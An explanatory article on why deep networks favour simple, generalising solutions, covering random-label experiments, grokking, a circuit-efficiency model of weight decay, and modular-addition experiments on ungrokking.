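# Circuit efficiency and implicit priors in deep networks: why simpler circuits are preferred

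## What it means for a network to prefer a simple solution

A deep neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, called the training data. Large networks often have far more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit every example but give different answers on other inputs. Some of these settings effectively store a list of answers. Others compute the rule behind the examples, so the network also works on new inputs, which researchers call generalising.

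Training tends to end at weights that generalise, and these tend to give simpler solutions than the alternatives. Researchers have offered three main explanations: a simple solution needs smaller weights, it occupies more of the space of possible weights, or the training procedure reaches it first. "Prefer" is shorthand for any of these tendencies, since the network does not choose between solutions.

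### The random-label puzzle

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on the functions a method can learn. A method that can return only a limited set of functions cannot fit arbitrary data, so when it does fit the training data, its success is probably not an accident. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this explanation could hold for deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image networks on the relabelled data.

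One of these networks, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on its training photographs whether the labels were real or random. On new photographs, it was 85.75% accurate after training on real labels and 9.78% accurate after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, although the experimenters had not retuned any training settings for the task.

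Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this is a problem for the classical account. If training could reach only a small set of functions, networks trained on random labels should have made many errors on the training data, but they made almost none. The set of reachable functions is therefore large, and something other than its size must explain why training on real labels finds a function that generalizes well.

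An obvious candidate is regularisation, the techniques that engineers add to training to discourage overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues removed weight decay, which pushes weights to be small, the test accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 86.03% to 85.75%. Removing every explicit regulariser on ImageNet lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. So regularisation helps, but most of the selection happens without it.

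### A network that adds on a five-hour clock

Suppose a network has to learn addition modulo 5, which is addition on a clock with five hours. For example, 3 + 4 gives 7, which wraps round to 2. The network trains on 15 of the addition table's 25 cells and is tested on the other 10. Each test cell has five possible entries, so 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) completed tables agree with the training data, and exactly one of them is addition. A learner that picked among these tables at random would get about one test cell in five right.

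*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with functions that take seven binary digits and return one. If a network trains on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data, and a learner that chooses uniformly among them does no better than chance on the other 64.

For each input, the clock network produces five raw scores, called logits, one per possible answer. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total turns them into probabilities. If the correct answer to 3 + 4 has a logit of 3 and the other four answers have logits of 0, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.83. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples. For this example, the loss is 0.18. Doubling all the logits raises the probability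 to 0.99 and lowers the loss to 0.01, even though the network's answer was already correct. Loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%, so training can continue to change the network.

Gradient descent is the usual training method. At each step, it computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a few examples at a time.

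Larger weights generally mean larger logits, so cross-entropy alone pushes the weights up. Weight decay pushes them down. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the combined quantity, the penalised loss, as

penalised loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. (Many current training recipes shrink the weights in a separate step instead, which has a similar but not identical effect.)

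A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. The clock network might contain a memorising circuit, which stores the 15 training answers, or a generalising circuit, which does the addition. It might also contain both, each contributing part of the final logits.

Different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, and rescaling weights can too. A ReLU neuron passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, so an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4 give the same output as weights of 2 and 2. The squared weights sum to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second. Since the parameter norm depends on the weights chosen, the norm of a function has to be defined as the smallest norm among all the settings that compute it.

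Linear models show how training can select a solution without any penalty. Suppose a model multiplies two input features by two weights and adds the results, and that its only training example has features (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can only add multiples of the example's feature vector to the weights, so it moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), the fitting solution with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models with at least as many features as examples. A preference that comes from the training algorithm rather than an explicit penalty is called an implicit bias.

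They also found that a smaller norm did not go with better generalisation when they changed how the inputs were represented. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

### Grokking

A larger experiment, similar to the clock example, made the selection visible. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. The networks were transformers, the type used in current language models, and had two layers and about 400,000 weights. Each number appeared as a separate symbol, and the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

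The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect at close to a million. For much of the time before that rise, the loss on the unseen half was increasing. The researchers named this late jump in accuracy grokking.

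That run used no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. In a comparison on permutations of five objects, however, weight decay had the largest effect of all the interventions tried, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most of the others. So weight decay helped grokking considerably but was not necessary for it.

The amount of training data also mattered a great deal. When the networks trained on 25–30% of the permutation table, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. On some tables, the networks did not generalise within the allotted training. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

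In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later induced grokking on image, language and molecule data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression.

Grokking is useful here because a single run passes through both kinds of solution. The network first fits the training data by memorising it, and much later reaches a solution that generalises. The solution that training finds first can differ from the one it settles on, so the claim that training "prefers" one of them needs a definition of "prefers".

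### Three senses of "preferred"

**Lower penalised loss.** A network may prefer a solution because that solution has the lower total of cross-entropy and weight penalty at the end of training. If two circuits produce equally large correct logits, the more efficient one, which needs less parameter norm, has the lower total. This comparison predicts where training would settle if it ran long enough and did not get stuck, but not how long that would take.

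Alternatively, the preferred solution may be the one that more settings of the weights produce. If we drew weights at random many times and kept only the draws that fit the training data, the solution that appeared most often would have the most volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the volume hypothesis as the claim that solutions that generalise well occupy much more of weight space than those that generalise poorly, so SGD is more likely to land among them. The underlying quantity is the prior over functions, the probability that random weights compute a given function. The local learning coefficient is a related but separate measurement that concerns the volume around one trained solution.

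A network can prefer a simple solution in the sense that gradient descent reaches it long before a more complex one. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites the well-known pattern that networks often learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. Whether an early solution survives depends on how training continues and when the engineer stops it.

An invented example shows that the three can conflict. Suppose only two solutions fit the training data, a rule and a list. Each uses ten weights and has a cross-entropy of 0.02. The penalty strength α is 0.01. The rule's weights are small but must be set precisely, while the list's are large but can be set imprecisely.

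| | Rule | List |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 1 | 3 |
| Parameter norm | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Penalised loss | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Tolerance on each weight | ±0.01 | ±0.1 |
| Chance of a random hit, weights uniform between −5 and 5 | about 10⁻²⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Steps before gradient descent finds it | 50,000 | 500 |

The rule has the lower penalised loss, but the list occupies ten billion times as much volume in parameter space, and training finds it first. Stopping after 1,000 steps therefore gives the list. Training for longer may give the rule, provided that a downhill path leads to it.

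Small changes to the set-up can change which solution has the greater volume without affecting the comparisons of norms or step counts. If the list tolerated errors of only ±0.001, for example, the rule would have the greater volume. Any comparison of volumes also depends on the distribution from which weights are drawn. With the original tolerances, but with weights drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation 1 instead of a uniform range, large weights become rare and the rule's volume is about twenty million times the list's.

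These disagreements also appear in published research. Varma and colleagues attribute grokking to a conflict between order and penalised loss, since the network learns the memorising circuit sooner but the generalising circuit has a lower penalised loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small norm and short programs for one class of networks, but only for the best possible solution, and suspects that randomly drawn weights would not show the same preference. Pakman and colleagues compared gradient learning with random sampling on small image tasks and found that the advantage of gradient learning generally shrank as the training set grew. The amount of data therefore seems to affect how far volume can stand in for the training algorithm.

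### Measures of simplicity

"Simple" needs the same care as "preferred". Four measures recur in the research:

| Measure | What it measures | Simpler means |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | The smallest overall weight size with which a network can compute the function | Smaller |
| Program length | The shortest program that computes the function (its Kolmogorov complexity) | Shorter |
| Circuit size | The fewest logic gates that compute the function | Fewer |
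| Volume | The share of random weight settings that compute the function | Larger |

In "circuit size", "circuit" is used in its older sense to mean a diagram of logic gates rather than a mechanism inside a trained network.

The four measures can rank solutions differently. A program that repeats one step a million times can be a few lines long, while a circuit without loops may need separate gates for every repetition. Program length also depends on the programming language, and norm depends on how the network is wired. Theorems link some pairs of measures, but each holds only under certain conditions. Musat's is one example, and *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) connects circuit size to a measure of weight size in one common architecture. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes the practical trade-off: minimum-norm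 results are clean but hold mainly in restricted settings, whereas description length applies everywhere but is hard to measure in a real network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still list as an open question whether deep learning minimises any precise notion of complexity, and if so, which one.

Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, we would still need to explain why simple functions generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical theory has theorems linking small sets of functions to good generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. A preference for simple functions helps only when the data have a pattern that is simple in the same sense. With CIFAR-10's random labels there was no pattern to match, and the same network, trained in the same way,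 did no better than guessing.

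## How weight decay divides strength between two circuits

The explanation based on small weights is the easiest of the three to put into equations. Weight decay should favour the circuit that needs less parameter norm, but that circuit could either take over completely or just end up stronger than the other. Varma and colleagues built a model simple enough to work out algebraically which of these happens, and then used it to imitate grokking.

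### Two lookup tables

The model has two circuits, each a fixed lookup table with no neurons. For every input, including those outside the training data, the generalising circuit gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to every other answer. The memorising circuit does the same on training inputs, but on each test input it gives its logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Training changes only the circuits' strengths, w_G and w_M, which multiply the outputs of the generalising and memorising circuits before the model adds them together.

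On a training input, the correct answer has a logit of w_G + w_M, the combined strength of the generalising and memorising circuits, so cross-entropy depends only on the total. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the strengths add up to 8. The correct answer to a training question then has a probability of 0.96, however the 8 is divided. On test inputs, the correct answer has a probability of 0.91 if the generalising circuit has strength 7 and the memorising circuit has strength 1, but only 0.002 if the strengths are swapped. Training cross-entropy is the same in both cases, so any preference between them has to come from the weight penalty.

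### What efficiency means

An efficient circuit produces large correct logits from a small parameter norm. Varma and colleagues scale circuits to produce the same average logit, then compare their parameter norms. They write P for a circuit's norm at strength 1, and the circuit with the smaller P is more efficient.

The model also needs a rule for how the norm grows as a circuit gets stronger. In a network with κ layers of ReLU neurons and no biases (constants added to a neuron's input), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. Doubling all the weights in a three-layer network, for example, makes its logits eight times as large. Conversely, making the logits w times as large requires weights that are w^(1/κ) times as large. Varma and colleagues therefore give a circuit of strength w a norm of P × w^(1/κ), which means that

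squared norm of a circuit = P² × w^(2/κ)

They allow κ to be any positive number, so it need not correspond to an actual count of layers.

P is a better measure of efficiency than the ratio of a circuit's logit to its norm, which looks simpler but changes with the circuit's strength unless κ is 1. For example, suppose κ = 2 and two circuits have P = 1 and P = 2. At strength 1, the more efficient circuit has a logit of 1 and a norm of 1, so its ratio is 1. At strength 9, the less efficient circuit has a logit of 9 and a norm of 6, so its ratio is 1.5. The less efficient circuit has the higher ratio only because it is stronger.

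With efficiency defined, Varma and colleagues claim that three ingredients are enough to produce grokking:

1. There is a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, and both perform well on the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly, so the memorising circuit is stronger early in training.

The lookup tables provide the first ingredient, and setting P_G below P_M provides the second.

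### Dividing a fixed total

Suppose the two strengths must add up to 10, κ is 1, and the generalising and memorising circuits have P = 1 and P = 2. The combined squared norm is then w_G² + 4w_M². It is 100 if the generalising circuit has all 10 units of strength. Moving 1 unit to the memorising circuit lowers it to 85, and moving 2 lowers it to 80, but moving 3 raises it to 85. The norm is therefore smallest when the split is 8 to 2, so the less efficient memorising circuit keeps a fifth of the total strength.

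The memorising circuit keeps its share because the weight decay penalty rises faster as a circuit gets stronger. Raising the generalising circuit's strength from 9 to 10 adds 19 to the penalty, while raising the memorising circuit's strength from 0 to 1 adds only 4.

More generally, a small increase in a circuit's strength costs (2/κ) × P² × w^(2/κ − 1) per unit. If κ is below 2, this cost is zero for an absent circuit and rises as the circuit grows. At the cheapest division, both circuits must have the same cost per unit, since otherwise moving a little strength from one to the other would reduce the norm. Setting the two costs equal and rearranging gives

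w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

Suppose the memorising circuit has twice the P of the generalising circuit. At κ = 1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 4 to 1. At κ = 1.5, the exponent is 6 and the ratio is 64 to 1.

| κ | Squared norm grows as | Cheapest division when P_G = 1 and P_M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w² | 4 to 1 |
| 1.2 | w^1.67 | 8 to 1 |
| 1.5 | w^1.33 | 64 to 1 |
| 2 | w | All to the generalising circuit |
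| 4 | √w | All to the generalising circuit |

At κ = 1.9, the formula gives a ratio of about 275 billion to 1, so one circuit has practically all the strength well before κ reaches 2. Circuits with similar P share strength more evenly. At κ = 1.5, a memorising circuit whose P is only 10% higher would keep 36% of the strength.

This agrees with the theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for any number of circuits with identical logits on the training data. When κ is below 2, each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)), so the ratio of two circuits' strengths is the formula above. When κ is 2 or more, any circuit whose P is above the lowest gets no strength. The ratio does not depend on the strength of weight decay, α, so stronger decay lowers the total but divides it in the same proportions. Varma and colleagues rely on this when they make predictions about trained networks.

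In an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Varma gave a shortcut for finding the threshold. Weight decay penalizes the squared norm. If logits grow faster than the squared norm, each extra unit of logit adds less penalty, which favors concentrating the norm in one circuit. If they grow more slowly, each extra unit adds more penalty, which favors spreading the norm across circuits. Filan compared this to deciding whether to put all of one's money into the best investment.

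Statisticians have derived the same powers from a different starting point. Suppose a model coefficient is the product of two numbers, and the penalty applies to the sum of their squares. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when the two numbers are equal in size, and this minimum is proportional to the size of the product. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) uses this fact to reproduce the lasso, a standard method whose linear penalty can set coefficients exactly to zero. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) extends the result to k multiplied factors, where the penalty grows as the 2/k power of the product. The borderline is again at k = 2, where the penalty is linear. This supports the penalty rule for structures that are products of k factors, but it does not show that the circuits in a trained network have that form.

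### When the cheaper circuit loses

The theorem describes the lowest possible penalised loss, which gradient descent may not reach. When κ is above 2, the penalty is a concave function of circuit strength, so the first increase in a new circuit's strength adds more to the penalty than later increases of the same size.

With κ = 4, the same two circuits and a total strength of 10, the squared norm becomes √w_G + 4√w_M. It is 12.6 if the memorising circuit has all the strength and 3.2, a quarter as much, if the generalising circuit does. But starting from pure memorisation, moving 0.1 to the generalising circuit raises the squared norm to 12.9. It keeps rising until about 0.6 has moved, and it does not fall below its starting value until about 2.2 has moved. Gradient descent takes small downhill steps, so it would stay with the memorising circuit.

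Both single-circuit solutions are therefore local minima, points from which every small change raises the loss. If the total can vary too, leaving both circuits at zero is another local minimum for the same reason. At κ = 2 exactly, the cost is w_G + 4w_M, so any transfer to the generalising circuit, however small, reduces the norm, and the memorising solution is no longer a local minimum.

By the scaling argument, an ordinary three-layer ReLU network would have κ = 3, so its starting point can decide which circuit wins. *Smoothing the Edges* shows that splitting each strength into factors preserves local minima, so doing this would not remove the dependence on the starting point. Varma and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by setting κ to 1.2. Their simulations therefore do not test whether weight decay can move a network out of a memorising local minimum.

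### Controlling the speed of learning

If gradient descent adjusted w_G and w_M directly, both would start to grow at the same rate, because each adds equally to the correct logit on the training data. To make one circuit grow more slowly, Varma and colleagues write each strength as the product of two numbers, called subweights, and let gradient descent adjust those. The gradient for one subweight is proportional to the value of the other, so a circuit that starts with small subweights grows slowly.

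In the run that imitates grokking, each circuit's first subweight starts at 0, which makes all the logits 0. The second subweight starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising circuit. The learning rate is 0.01, so after one step the first subweights are about 0.01 and 0.00005. Each circuit's strength is the product of its two subweights, or about 0.01 for the memorising circuit and 0.00000025 for the generalising circuit. The memorising circuit is about 40,000 times stronger because the generalising circuit's small starting subweight reduces both the gradient and the product.

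Growth then accelerates, because each subweight's increase speeds up the other's. The memorising circuit quickly fits the training data and stops growing when the push from cross-entropy balances the weight decay penalty for adding strength. At that point, cross-entropy pushes up the generalising circuit equally. But the generalising circuit is still tiny, and at κ = 1.2 a tiny circuit incurs almost no penalty per unit of added strength, so it keeps growing. Once it is large enough to raise the total logit noticeably, the push from cross-entropy weakens. Each unit of the memorising circuit's strength then adds more penalty than it removes in cross-entropy, so that circuit shrinks.

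The subweights affect only the speed of learning, because the penalty still depends on the overall strength. Ordinary weight decay on the two subweights would have made the penalty linear in strength, as in the statistical result above, and the solution with the lowest penalty would have had no memorisation.

### Three simulations

Varma and colleagues ran the model with all three ingredients, then varied the efficiency and the speed separately. All runs used 113 possible answers, κ = 1.2 and α = 0.005.

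| Run | P_G | P_M | Starting subweight, generalising | Starting subweight, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Efficiency reversed | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With all three ingredients, the model showed the pattern of grokking. The training loss fell early while the test loss stayed high. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably only at around step 2,500, and then replaced most of the memorising circuit. The test loss and the total parameter norm then fell. The formula predicts a final ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of the generalising circuit, so the model should retain a little memorisation, but too little to prevent correct answers on test inputs.

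When Varma and colleagues made the generalising circuit the less efficient one, the test loss stayed high throughout, and they report that the generalising circuit never grew. The formula, however, gives it one-eighth of the memorising circuit's strength at the optimum, since κ is below 2. Even if the generalising circuit had reached that strength, the memorising circuit would still have determined the test answers.

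When the two circuits developed at the same speed, the generalising circuit was at least as strong as the memorising circuit throughout training. The test loss stayed close to the training loss, with no late improvement. In the model, grokking appeared only when the more efficient circuit was also the slower one to develop.

### What fixed circuits leave out

Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check that the ingredients are sufficient, not as a quantitative prediction about real networks. The check succeeds, but they chose the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so the simulation cannot explain why a generalising circuit in a trained network would be more efficient or develop more slowly. They argue that whether it is more efficient depends on how much training data there is. On its slower development, Varma suggested to Filan that a network can memorise one example at a time,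 whereas a generalising circuit needs several components that are useful only together. He thought it was an open question why training strengthens those components before they work together, although a randomly initialised network may already contain weak versions of them.

The formula for dividing strength assumes that the two circuits have separate weights and interact only through the sum of their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic". He said that in trained networks, much of the parameter norm comes from the same weights during memorisation and after generalisation, far more than chance would produce. When circuits share weights, their squared norms don't simply add, so the formula may not hold.

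A real network can also strengthen a circuit by copying it. Two copies at half strength give the same logits as one at full strength, but their total squared norm is half as large at κ = 1 and 41% larger at κ = 4. Copying reduces the squared norm whenever κ is below 2, which is also when the model predicts a mixture of the two circuits. A circuit with room for more copies could therefore end up with a larger share than its P alone would imply.

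The model's test accuracy is unrealistic too. Every test input has the same pair of competing logits, w_G for the right answer and w_M for a wrong one, so accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as w_G exceeds w_M. Trained networks pass through intermediate accuracies. Varma attributed this to the generalising circuit giving more confident answers on some inputs than on others.

The length of the delay is a separate question from the final division. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats the delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink a large memorising solution to the size of a generalising one. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight at every step, so the predicted delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the squared norms, divided by the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. Across 293 training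 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both settings. But the lookup-table model predicts roughly the same scaling. In that model, the delay is the time the generalising circuit takes to grow, and stronger decay leaves a larger push from cross-entropy to drive that growth. The observed scaling is therefore weak evidence about which process causes the delay.

Norm and logit size always rise together in the model, but *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separated them and found that logit size mattered more for timing. Truong trained small networks on modular addition and rescaled their weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Raising that constant norm by 15% made the networks take 3.4 times as long to generalise. Keeping the higher norm but dividing the logits by a fixed number before calculating the loss, which returned them to their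 original scale, removed 83% of the extra delay for one modulus and 89% for another. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, a higher norm still slowed generalisation, but logit size could not account for the effect. These experiments measured how long grokking takes and did not test which circuit has the lower penalised loss.

In the model, the weight penalty drives the switch between circuits by construction. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that in a real network, finding a general solution may allow the norm to shrink, rather than the reverse. Smaller weights also make each training step larger relative to the weights, which could speed up grokking. In the paper's experiments, networks generalised quickly and consistently when the researchers kept rescaling them to a constant norm, but networks whose norm could change did so only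 with strong weight decay.

The model also assumes that training follows the gradient of the penalised loss. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested learning rules that do not, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient. Several of them fitted the modular addition training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 passes through it. The paper's explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight that does not affect the training outputs, while these rules can preserve it. That fits the weight-decay account of grokking, but it also means adding weight decay is not enough if the learning rule counteracts it.

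Finally, the model cannot produce grokking without weight decay. With α set to zero, both circuits in the grokking simulation would keep growing in the same proportion, so the generalising circuit would remain 40,000 times weaker than the memorising circuit however long training lasted. However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay in modular arithmetic networks whose norm was rising.

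## Modular addition: four predictions tested

Varma and colleagues argued that the amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient, and from this they derived four predictions about trained networks. They tested these mainly on addition modulo 113, a larger version of the five-hour clock. Its table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, each with 113 possible answers. The task suited the tests because another group had already worked out how a trained network does the addition.

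### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of this table with strong weight decay. It fitted the training data within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the data) and reached near-perfect test accuracy after about 10,000. They examined the weights and found that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle.

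On the five-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 72°. To work out 3 + 4, the network would go through three steps.

1. It looks up each number's position on the circle, as a cosine and a sine. The number 3 sits at 216°, with a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The number 4 sits at 288°, with a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95.

2. It combines the two positions using the standard identities for adding angles, where ω is the angle of one hour:

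   cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa × cos ωb − sin ωa × sin ωb

   sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa × cos ωb + cos ωa × sin ωb

The results are −0.81 and 0.59, which correspond to 144°, or 2 o'clock. The wrap-around needs no extra step because a full turn leaves the sine and cosine unchanged.

3. For each possible answer c, it calculates a logit that is largest when c matches the sum:

   cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) × cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) × sin ωc

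| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The second step requires multiplication, which an ordinary layer of neurons does not do directly. The transformer does much of it in its attention layer, which multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another.

With 113 hours on the clock, neighbouring positions are so close that the correct answer has a logit of 1 and the nearest wrong answers have 0.998. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds the results. At frequency k, increasing a number by 1 moves its position by k/113 of a circle. Each frequency gives two wrong answers a logit of 0.998, but which two depends on the frequency. At frequency 14, for example, the answers that are wrong by 8 get 0.998, while at frequency 35 they get −0.990. Adding the two frequencies gives those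 answers about 0.01 and the correct answer 2. Answers that are wrong by 16 still get 1.96, so the network needs a third frequency to separate them clearly from the correct answer.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except these five reduced it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. These interventions show that the network depends on the rotation circuit. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with different frequencies, three or four each.

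Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, the network relied increasingly on the key frequencies to answer the training examples, and the sum of its squared weights fell, while the training and test losses barely changed. The test loss dropped only later, as the network lost what it had memorised. The generalising circuit therefore developed slowly and well before test accuracy jumped, as Varma and colleagues' account requires.

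Other networks can organise the calculation differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found that some learning rules concentrated the same periodic calculation in a few neurons and others spread it across nearly all of them, with little variation between seeds.

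The method also extends beyond addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition by treating the numbers as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 2.

### Why the amount of data should matter

Suppose we train a network with weight decay, then add one more example to its training data. If the network already gives the right answer for that example, its logits and norm can stay the same. If it gives a wrong answer, it has to change, which will probably require a larger norm.

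A generalising circuit's efficiency should not depend on the size of the dataset, because the circuit gets new examples right, whereas a memorising circuit gets nearly all of them wrong and so should become less efficient as the dataset grows. Varma and colleagues assume that memorising is more efficient for a tiny dataset, such as four examples. If so, there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below this size and the generalising circuit above it. A small task may never reach this size, since memorising even its complete table could be more efficient than generalising.

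The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, just as it does not change how strength is divided between the lookup tables. Suppose that, at some fixed logit size, the circuit that computes the rule has a squared norm of 900, and each memorised answer adds 1 to the memorising circuit's squared norm. The two squared norms are then equal at 900 examples, which is the critical size. Doubling the decay strength doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the penalties are still equal at 900 examples.

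This reasoning holds only if there is some weight decay, training is long enough to reach the optimum, and the decay is weak enough for the network to fit its data. It also assumes that norm grows with logit size by the same rule in both circuits (the same κ). Otherwise, the circuit with the smaller norm at small logits could have the larger norm at large logits. Weight decay affects logit size, so it could then change the critical dataset size.

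Varma and colleagues made four predictions:

- As the dataset grows, a memorising circuit needs more norm to produce the same logits, while a generalising circuit does not.
- A network that has already generalised will go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset well below the critical size. They call this ungrokking, and expect a sharp transition as the dataset shrinks.
- Test accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
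- Near the critical size, a network may improve late in training but reach only middling test accuracy. They call this semi-grokking.

### Measuring efficiency

Testing the first prediction required networks with only one type of circuit. To get networks that only memorised, Varma and colleagues trained them on random labels, so there was no rule to learn, and assumed that the memorising circuit accounted for the whole parameter norm.

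For generalising circuits, Varma and colleagues trained networks on large datasets and checked how closely the logits matched the rotation method. A network's logits for every pair of numbers and every possible answer form a list of 113³ (about 1.4 million) values. The rotation method can produce only combinations of 56 patterns, one for each distinct frequency. These combinations make up the trigonometric subspace. The researchers required more than 95% of the list's norm, a measure of its size, to come from this subspace.

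They varied the dataset size, weight decay and random seed, and recorded the correct logit and parameter norm of each trained network. They then grouped the networks into six bands by logit size to compare norms at roughly equal logits. Within these bands, the norm of memorising networks rose with dataset size, while that of generalising networks stayed flat. Both results matched the prediction.

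Results for individual seeds varied widely around the averages. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than generalising ones, and at the extremes they could be more efficient. Across all generalising networks, those with larger norms did not visibly have larger logits. The expected relationship appeared only among runs that shared a seed and dataset size. Varma and colleagues suggest that the seed determines which frequencies a network uses, and that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

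The measured efficiencies may also differ from those that matter during ordinary training. With real labels, a + b has the same answer as b + a, so a network can memorise both cells together. Independent random labels prevent this, which could make memorising look less efficient than it is on the real task. The bands also use the size of the correct logit, whereas cross-entropy depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. Neither problem would obviously produce the difference in trend, but both could shift the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

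In Truong and colleagues' experiments on modular tasks, a network's squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large just after it memorised its data as after it generalised. This ratio compares two moments in training rather than two circuits at the same logit size. In a run that Varma and colleagues examined in detail, the parameter norm fell between epochs 200 and 1,500 while their estimates of both circuits' logits rose. They suggest that training may have been removing weights that neither circuit needed. A ratio taken over time could therefore exaggerate how much norm memorising requires.

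### Ungrokking

To test for ungrokking, Varma and colleagues first trained networks to perfect accuracy on the whole addition table. They then continued training on a small part of the table and tested the networks on the rest. One set of runs used seven dataset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each.

On the smallest datasets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Plotted against dataset size, final test accuracy dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Both predictions about ungrokking therefore held on this task.

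Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. Test accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly zero. On most tasks, the transition happened at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

In these experiments, the network lost a working rule when the researchers removed training examples, even though the rule still answered every remaining example correctly. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while training on new material, because here there was no new material. If grokking happened only because rules take a long time to find, we would not expect a network to lose a rule it had already found. Ungrokking is therefore the strongest evidence of the four for the efficiency account.

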